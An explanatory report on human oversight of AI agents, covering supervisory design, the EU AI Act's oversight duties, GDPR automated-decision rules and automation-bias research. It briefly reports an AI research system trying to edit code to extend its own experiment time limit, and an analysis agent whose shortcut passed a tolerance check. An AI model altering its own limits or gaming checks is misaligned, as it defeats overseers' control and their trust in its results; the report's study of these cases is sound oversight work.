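# Human oversight of AI agents as supervision: designing it, testing it and deciding who answers

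## What it means to treat oversight as supervision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for some systems, and many companies promise it in their policies. Companies often respond to the requirement by adding a software feature, such as a button that a person must press before the system proceeds, a log of what the system did, or a switch that stops it. These features protect people only when someone uses them, and how well that person uses them depends on things outside the software, such as what they know about the work and whether their employer lets them refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply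 adding a person to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

### From one answer to a course of action

An AI agent plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, whereas a chatbot returns an answer for a person to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model, which interprets the goal and writes the plan, joined to an "action layer", which executes the plan through files, services and other software. Errors can arise both when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the action layer carries it out. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. A user who gives an agent a goal therefore delegates decisions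 about how to do the job as well as the work itself.

One task from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why checking the result is not enough. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the team's tolerance for a correct answer. The researchers then reconstructed the run and found that the agent had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's mean speed. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced an equally tidy file with a wrong answer.

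An agent's supervisor has to consider the steps the agent took, the assumptions behind them and the tools it used, as well as the result. Some steps take effect before there is any final output, as when an agent deletes a file or sends an email halfway through a task. But inspecting every step would remove most of the reason for using an agent, and much of the difficulty of oversight comes from this conflict.

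The person who does this watching is often called an "operator", but the word's meaning varies by field. In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, the operator is the person at the control panel, and the EDPS uses "human operator" in much the same way. The AI Act uses the word for companies and other bodies in the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists providers (which develop AI systems), deployers (which use them under their own authority), importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. The AI industry also uses the word in another sense. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, operators are the companies and individuals that build products on those models. They often do not watch the conversation in real time, which makes this sense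 nearly the opposite of the control-room one. In this report, an operator is the person who runs an agent on a task and can interrupt it. A subject-matter expert is someone who knows the field well enough to judge whether the agent's work is right, and a reviewer is anyone, operator or expert, who judges an output or action before or after it takes effect.

### Technical controls and supervisory arrangements

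A technical control is a software feature that allows or forces a check, such as an approval prompt, a permission limit, a log or a stop switch. A supervisory arrangement is the people, duties, authority, time, information and reporting lines through which an organisation oversees a system. It includes the technical controls those people use, because nobody can supervise an agent without some way to see what it is doing and stop it.

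A company can add an approval prompt to a finished product to meet a requirement without changing anybody's job, but it cannot add supervision that way, because somebody has to plan the agent's permissions and the person's work together. The permissions determine how many cases reach a person, and they should be set according to what that person can properly judge in a day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names work design as a critical and overlooked dimension of AI oversight, and the habits of software builders help explain why it is overlooked. Passi and Singh hold that a user needs to know the system, observe what it does, control it and be able to intervene in time, and that intervention depends on the other three. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control; a confirmation prompt is easier to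 build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Still, there is a good case for technical controls. A spending limit works at any hour and treats every case alike, and an auditor can test it in an afternoon. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) argues from an operations management perspective that a person who is ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager may behave less predictably than a program with fixed parameters, and that the predictable system may be preferable for managing risk. The EDPS likewise wants guardrails that halt a system when conditions exceed what it can handle, because a person's awareness of those limits is not sufficient protection.

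But a control has weaknesses too. It checks only what somebody thought to specify, which is how the fruit-fly analysis passed its tolerance test. It also has to be something the agent can't change. In 2024 Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and set a time limit on its experiments. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

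Supervision supplies judgment in cases that nobody specified. In 2023 Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives in industries such as airlines, hotels, banking and retail, who gave pricing as an example. Some reported that a pricing algorithm tends to pursue revenue alone, and some thought people were better at weighing revenue against what customers will accept. Supervision's second advantage is that it gives an organisation someone who can answer for what happened. The interviews fit this, since none of the executives described an AI system that only another digital system oversaw, but ten interviews from before agents were in wide use are weak evidence about agents. Salgado-Criado also points out that when a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be responsible although no person decided anything at the moment of failure. A company can therefore be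 responsible without an overseer, but an overseer close to the system can explain how it behaved in the case at hand.

### A working definition and two layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as organised work. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Organisations often distribute this activity among several people, and at least one person must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for action. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

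"Deliberate" means that somebody has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. An employee who happens to see an agent's messages in a shared inbox is not overseeing the agent.

"Distributed" means that there can be several overseers doing different work. An operator may watch single outputs while a subject-matter expert takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks that the front line and the developers talk to each other. Dividing the work can also make responsibility unclear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility.

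In this definition, monitoring means continually comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, which may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A reviewer who has not been given a standard has nothing to compare the agent's work with. Intervening means correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or retraining or redesigning the system. It requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. The EDPS gives an example of understanding without the power to act. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

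Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of "effective" oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, they detect errors and decide whether to override the system. At the highest, they correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. All three levels are defined by results, so having an approval prompt is not enough to make oversight effective.

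The framework then separates the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer includes the job's goal and risks, the AI system, any people who work with the system, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer monitors all of that and has its own goals, people, tools and rules. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the split with software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The software, the radiologists who read its flags and the clinical protocols belong to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy, a program that records diagnoses for audit, and the time the hospital allots for review.

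People are optional in the task layer, because a system may do the job alone, but the oversight layer must have people, with or without technology. On this model, a firm that has bought a monitoring dashboard but assigned nobody to it has no oversight layer. Gaube and colleagues also divide the oversight layer into three kinds of work. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system or the task, and compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts.

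### In the loop and on the loop

Much writing on oversight uses an older vocabulary of loops. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) records definitions that the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave at the Dagstuhl seminar. A person is "in the loop" when they approve the system's output, and "on the loop" when they monitor its decisions and can intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this into a test of cause and effect by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, but if the output takes effect anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a payment prompt that waits for approval makes the person a gate, while one that looks almost identical on the screen but sends the payment after thirty seconds unless somebody objects makes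 the person a switch.

For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor the system and is in a position to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Contrary to common usage, clicking "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer. They leave open how much risk reduction is enough, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Salgado-Criado reaches a similar view through control theory. A person who takes part in every decision cycle is a component of the control system, whereas oversight is "meta-control", the power to change or withdraw that control from outside. On this view, a firm that puts someone in the loop merely to carry responsibility for it has made a basic design error, because nobody independent is left to monitor it.

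Other writers draw the line less strictly. The EDPS counts a person who reviews an output before it takes effect as an overseer, and Gaube and colleagues let one radiologist both use a diagnostic tool and oversee it. Baum and Laux themselves accept that one person may have to hold both roles. In that case, they want either an independent colleague who reviews patterns across cases or a design that shows the approver where an outside benchmark disagrees. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a firm that relies on approvals also needs somebody to monitor them.

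Both arrangements are harder to apply to agents, because agents can act faster and on a larger scale than anyone can follow. Baum and Laux therefore describe an anticipatory form of oversight, in which people set an agent's limits before it runs, then inspect what it did and revise the limits. Gaube and colleagues also doubt that real-time oversight is feasible in systems where several agents interact.

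### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that watching an automatic system is often harder than running one. She wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where machinery handled normal running and a person had to take over when something went wrong. A designer who distrusts the operator and automates as much as possible still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be the difficult ones. The operator's skill also fades from lack of use, although an emergency calls for more skill than normal running does.

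Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that the firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because where the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

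She recommends automatic alarms to catch rare events, and periods of manual control or simulator practice to maintain operators' skills. A process that is simple and cheap to stop should shut down automatically. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

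Not all of this applies to agents in the same way. The half-hour limit applies to a person watching a quiet display, but someone answering a stream of approval prompts has plenty to do. The danger for them is closer to the one Bainbridge saw in the log, where a person does the task without taking anything in. The point about reliability applies more directly. Passi and Singh observe that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent, a tendency related to what psychologists call automation bias.

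### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which discusses the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition lends itself to checking and is narrower than common usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than responsible or open.

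Under this definition, publishing information is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. An account that the actor gives only when it chooses does not qualify either. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the threat of consequences. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences may be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and the forum does not have to impose them itself.

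Even a complete log of an AI agent's actions is only material for an account. Somebody must still be able to explain and justify what they themselves did, and they can do so only where they had some choice. If a firm makes a person answerable for a failure without giving them the means to see or prevent it, that person becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, there to absorb the blame.

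### The same button in two firms

Suppose two online retailers buy the same agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides the amount and instructs the bank. Both retailers use the same approval prompt, which shows the customer's name, the amount and a one-line reason above a button marked "approve".

In the first firm, every refund goes to a clerk, who has about ten seconds to review it. The clerk can reject a single refund, but a rejected case returns to the queue and counts against the hourly target. Nobody has written down what makes a refund correct. If the clerk notices the agent repeating a mistake, the clerk has no way to stop the agent and no named person to tell.

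The second firm gives a trained reviewer five minutes per case, or 12 cases an hour. To do this without hiring thirty times as many people, it lets the agent pay small refunds by itself, with a cap on each payment and another on the day's total, and sends only about one case in thirty to the reviewer. The reviewer opens the order history and the complaint, applies a written refund standard and may suspend the agent at any time. A colleague checks a sample of the small refunds every week. The second firm thus relies more heavily on technical controls than the first, and the caps make the five-minute reviews possible.

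Now the agent refunds £600 for a sofa that the firm had already refunded under a different order number, and the finance director asks why. The first firm has a record that the clerk pressed the button at 10:42. The clerk can add that the amount looked plausible and that the earlier refund was not on the screen. Nobody can say why the payment seemed right, because nobody had the time or information to judge it. The conduct that needs explaining is the manager's decision to set that pace and withhold the power to stop the agent, but the record names only the clerk.

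The second firm may have made the same payment, since a reviewer with five minutes and a written standard can still miss a duplicate filed under another number. But the reviewer can say which records they opened and which rule they applied, so the finance director can judge whether the reviewer was careless, the standard was unclear or the order system didn't show the first refund. The reviewer can also report when they suspended the agent and how many similar payments they found. They are more exposed to criticism than the clerk, and more fairly so, because they had the means to prevent the loss. If the duplicate had been for £30, below the cap, no reviewer would have seen it before the money left, and the manager who set the cap would have to explain the loss.

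## Establishing what the law requires, and of whom

If the two retailers had been trading in the European Union, the AI Act would probably have let them supervise the refund agent as they liked. The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, and paying refunds is not a high-risk use. If a firm used an agent to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use, the firm would have one set of duties as the deployer and the agent's developer would have another as the provider.

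### Which agents, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. Or it may be a stand-alone system intended for one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

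Agents are hard to classify under this scheme because the classification depends on a system's purpose, and a general agent's purpose is whatever its user asks of it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. But if a firm repurposes a general office agent to screen job applicants, Article 25 can make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then normally supply documents and technical access, although under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. A firm should therefore read the agent's terms before giving it such work.

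A provider can also take a system out of the high-risk class by assessing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow a system that was only meant to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment in advance. The provider must still document its assessment, and national authorities may ask to see the documentation.

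The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The legislators' stated reasons were the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by Parliament's research service in October 2026, has the same two start dates. However, it says the legislators adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, which differs from the Official Journal and cannot be right, since the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release reports Parliament's final vote in June.

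Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so an agent's exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

Until then, the only training duty that applies to most agents is in Article 4, which covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since the amendment, they need only take measures to support it, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

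### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and the amendment did not change the article. Under its first paragraph, the provider must design a high-risk system, including with suitable interface tools, so that "natural persons" (human beings rather than companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A second program that watches the agent may therefore help the human overseer but can't replace them.

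Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. A reviewer is thus a further safeguard on a system that should already be accurate and well tested. The paragraph does not cover the firm's own financial losses, so a deployer that wants its reviewers to look for those has to add that task itself.

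The third paragraph requires oversight measures that are commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. They may be of two types:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible;
- measures that the provider identifies beforehand and the deployer carries out.

For a recruitment agent, a built-in measure might be a limit on how many applicants it can reject before it pauses. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction to have a recruiter who knows discrimination law check a sample of rejections every week. The provider may use either type or both, so it decides at the outset how much of the oversight will depend on the deployer's staff. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints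 they cannot override. Such a constraint would matter in cases like that of the research agent that tried to edit its own time limit.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
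- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A provider can supply most of what this list calls for through the interface and the instructions, but it cannot decide whether an employer will thank or reprimand a recruiter for pressing the stop button.

The fifth paragraph is stricter and covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. No other part of Article 14 specifies how many overseers are needed. EU or national law can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. This exception is wide, and it covers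 fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer must organise

The duties that concern people's jobs are mainly in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The first retailer would breach this requirement if its refund agent were high-risk, because the clerk had no authority to stop the agent.

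Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Somebody in the firm therefore needs the power to suspend the agent, and the reviewers need a quick way to reach that person. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

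The division between the two companies follows the line between technical controls and supervision fairly closely:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|
| Design for effective oversight, 14(1) | Provider | Technical controls, including the interface |
| Built-in measures, 14(3)(a) | Provider | Technical controls |
| Measures left to the deployer, 14(3)(b) | Provider identifies them, deployer carries them out | Supervision |
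| Abilities of the overseer, 14(4) | Provider | Information and controls for the overseer |
| Two-person verification, 14(5) | Provider plans for it, deployer carries it out | Supervision |
| Competent people with authority, 26(2) | Deployer | Supervision |
| Monitoring, reporting and suspension, 26(5) | Deployer | Supervision |
| Keeping logs, 26(6) | Deployer | Records for later review |

The supervisory duties are vaguer than the others. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article sets a number of cases per hour, a share of errors that reviewers must catch, or who an overseer reports to. "Necessary support" can reasonably include enough time, but each firm has to reach that conclusion itself. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), which studies how far the Act's oversight rules promote fairness, counts the lack of provisions on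 organisational oversight among the Act's main gaps. The vagueness is arguably justified, because a single staffing ratio would hardly suit both a hospital and a recruitment agency. As a result, though, two deployers can both believe they comply when one gives its reviewers ten seconds per case and the other gives them ten minutes.

### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier make three criticisms of the duty in Article 14 to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

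The first is that awareness is a weak requirement. A provider could read the duty as a notification requirement and do no more than put a warning in the manual. Some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, do not make anybody more aware of it.

They also think the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on too few companies. The psychological literature links automation bias to tiredness, training, workload, task difficulty, the social environment and interface design. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest, yet the Act mentions the bias only among the provider's obligations. The Act's risk classes also don't depend on whether a system's design encourages over-reliance.

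Their last criticism concerns proof. Researchers detect automation bias across many decisions, whereas a legal case may turn on one, and it is often unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system proposes to interview four of ten men and three of ten women, which gives

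$$\frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75,$$

so by the provider's measure the result is unfair. But one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter might sensibly judge that the process was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If the recruiter lets the list stand, it is very hard to show afterwards whether the cause was judgment or deference to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would turn to expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and, for instance, the time stamps on each decision.

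The text of the Act partly answers the second criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the bias as far as they control its causes. They also point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not make it effective. Both readings are plausible, but no court has yet had the opportunity to adopt them.

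Laux and Ruschemeier's remedy is to use harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how to meet the Act. A system that conforms to a published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. They want the standard on oversight to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. If it focused only on automation bias, providers might encourage overseers to reject correct outputs. The standard might include a checklist of known causes and remedies. They think the best approach might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that legislators would impose the expense.

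There is still time to do this, because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament timeline. A standard used to certify a product can improve the interface and the instructions, but it will do much less about a deployer who doubles the reviewers' caseload after buying the product. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and these may be a better place to deal with workload.

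### When a decision counts as solely automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is such a decision, but refusing a £30 refund probably isn't. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

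Much therefore depends on the word "solely". The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder for a bank to argue that its decisions fall outside Article 22 because an employee signs each one. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay and passed the score to lenders, who decided on the loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

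The Court had two reasons, according to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023). First, the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Second, a different ruling would have left a gap in protection, because the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is tied to Article 22.

The Court did not decide in SCHUFA how much a reviewer must do. The case involved two separate companies, and the Court did not set a rate of agreement above which human involvement stops counting. A reviewer may also agree with nearly every output because the system is nearly always right. Still, the judgment focuses on what determined the outcome, and a reviewer's signature is poor evidence of that. A firm that wants to rely on human involvement should be able to show that its reviewers examined the case themselves, had information beyond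 the score, and were able to decide differently and sometimes did.

An organisation can therefore comply with the AI Act and still breach Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, a decision can still be solely automated even if the overseers have been trained and warned under the AI Act. The conflict is clearest when a person is on the loop. Someone who watches an agent process loan applications and steps in only when something looks wrong may well be providing effective oversight in the sense of Article 14. But no human took part in the decisions they let through, so those decisions need one of the three exceptions.

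The United Kingdom has put the test into legislation, which treats a decision as solely automated if nobody had a "meaningful" part in reaching it. Parliament also made failing the test less serious. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards, which has been in force since 5 February 2026. A British firm therefore has less reason than an EU one to add a token reviewer, because it can often automate the decision openly and offer the safeguards instead.

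The word "meaningful" still needs interpreting. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains how to recognise a solely automated decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The ICO's accompanying draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### When the agent is faster than the reviewer

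Suppose a recruitment agent screens 600 applications in ten minutes and emails rejected candidates as it goes. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need 50 hours. If the recruiter instead watches the agent, and notices after three minutes that it is rejecting everyone with a career break, it has already processed 180 applications. The stop button works, but the recruiter cannot "reverse" an email that somebody has read, and a half-finished batch may not be a safe state in which to halt.

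Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They think the legislators assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among well-defined roles. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Over a month the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. No single sale was alarming, so a supervisor looking for one serious error would have found little to stop. The amended Act mentions agents only as an example of emerging technology, in a list that defines which systems an assessment body is qualified to check. The amendment added no oversight duties for them.

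The wording of Article 14 allows a more favourable reading. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, but does not require them to approve every output. The measures must be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, and the overseer's abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate". On this reading, a provider may rely on spending caps, narrow permissions, delayed execution and checks on samples, and keep individual approval for the few actions that could do serious harm. The biometric rule supports this reading because it explicitly requires people to verify a result before anyone acts on it, which suggests that the general rule does not.

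Singapore's IMDA, which regulates communications and media, has similar guidance specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), cites the complacency that reliable systems encourage as one reason for these precautions. The guidance is not binding, but it addresses two matters that Article 14 leaves open: which actions should wait for a person's approval and whether anyone checks the reviewers.

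The proportionate reading seems the better one, since otherwise Article 14 would forbid many fast systems without mentioning speed. It still requires effective oversight, and more of it for an agent that acts more freely, because autonomy is one of the factors that determine how strong the measures must be. The recruitment agent could meet that standard if it held its rejections for a day while a recruiter compared a sample with the job criteria and looked at who was being rejected. If it has to send them at once, even the proportionate reading requires the provider to have some other way for a person to catch the error before it harms the candidates.

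## Estimating how many errors reviewers will catch

Holding an agent's rejections for a day lets a recruiter stop the wrong ones, but only if the recruiter notices them. Psychologists have studied how well people do this kind of checking since the 1990s. People catch some of a machine's errors but rarely all of them. In recent experiments, the share they corrected ranged from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and much of that variation seems to come from the kind of error and what the reviewer already knew.

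This share is the reviewer's catch rate, the proportion of real errors they detect and stop. It means little without the false alarm rate, the proportion of correct outputs they wrongly reject. For example, a recruiter who overturned all of the agent's rejections would catch every wrong one, but would also overturn every correct one and have to interview every candidate.

### From the cockpit to the approval queue

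The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used it for the habit of treating an automated cue as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. A few years later Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simple simulated flight task, and gave some of them an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events that it had not announced (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission).

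Someone who supervises a refund agent can make both errors. Approving the duplicate payment for the sofa is an error of commission. Overlooking a fraudulent claim because the agent did not flag it is an error of omission, which reviewers can hardly avoid if they see only the cases the agent refers to them. Nearly all the recent experiments test for errors of commission, because participants see one explicit answer at a time and judge whether it is right. There is less evidence on errors of omission, although an agent that works alone for an hour has many opportunities to leave something out of its report.

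In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished automation bias from complacency. A complacent person checks the underlying information too seldom, usually because other tasks need their attention. Automation bias appears in the decisions a person makes on an automated aid's advice. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on attention, and that someone can look straight at a figure that contradicts the aid without taking it in. They found both tendencies in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

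The distinction helps a firm choose a remedy. If the access logs show that a reviewer never opened the order history, the cause may be complacency, and a lighter caseload might help. If the reviewer opened it and still approved the duplicate, more time may not help.

### Why reviewers defer

Agreeing is usually less work than disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects checking with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. About half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to type in the right ones.

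The extra step made workers flag fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the workers who did not have to type anything. The added effort seems to have made people less willing to object to any figure, right or wrong. An approval screen that requires a written reason for rejections but not for approvals may well have the same effect.

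A heavy workload adds to the temptation. Parasuraman and Manzey associated complacency with several tasks competing for a person's attention, and Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had little time to decide. The clerk with ten seconds per refund is in both situations.

People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked volunteers to imagine that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. The volunteers judged whether each of 60 tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones, and a simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above each sample. The AI was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. In the first of three experiments, students who had no information about the AI's accuracy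 followed it more often on the last five of these errors than on the first five.

Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the next seven. The workers may have held opinions about AI too firm for three examples to change, or they may have judged each table separately. Either way, showing reviewers a few dramatic failures during training will not necessarily keep them alert for months.

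Seeing the machine's answer can lead people to make errors they would not have made alone. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, one group classified the samples without any AI. On the samples that the AI got wrong for the other groups, this group was wrong only 4 per cent of the time, while the groups who saw the AI's diagnosis were wrong 32 to 35 per cent of the time. All of them had passed a practice test, and the task needed no medical knowledge. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial suggestion anchoring, and it is a reason to let reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's. Vicente and Matute always showed the sample and the advice together, so their results do not indicate how much delaying the advice would help.

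### Visible errors and errors of understanding

The workers in *Bias in the Loop* were much better at catching some errors than others. They caught 82 per cent of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But when they had to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, the rate fell to 31 per cent. In one table, workers had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise that a figure was correct, and only 21 per cent judged it properly.

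These were the same people doing the same job, and a guide to the rules was at the bottom of every screen. The agent's shortcut in the fruit-fly analysis was also an error of understanding, and a reviewer could find it only by knowing how the analysis should be done.

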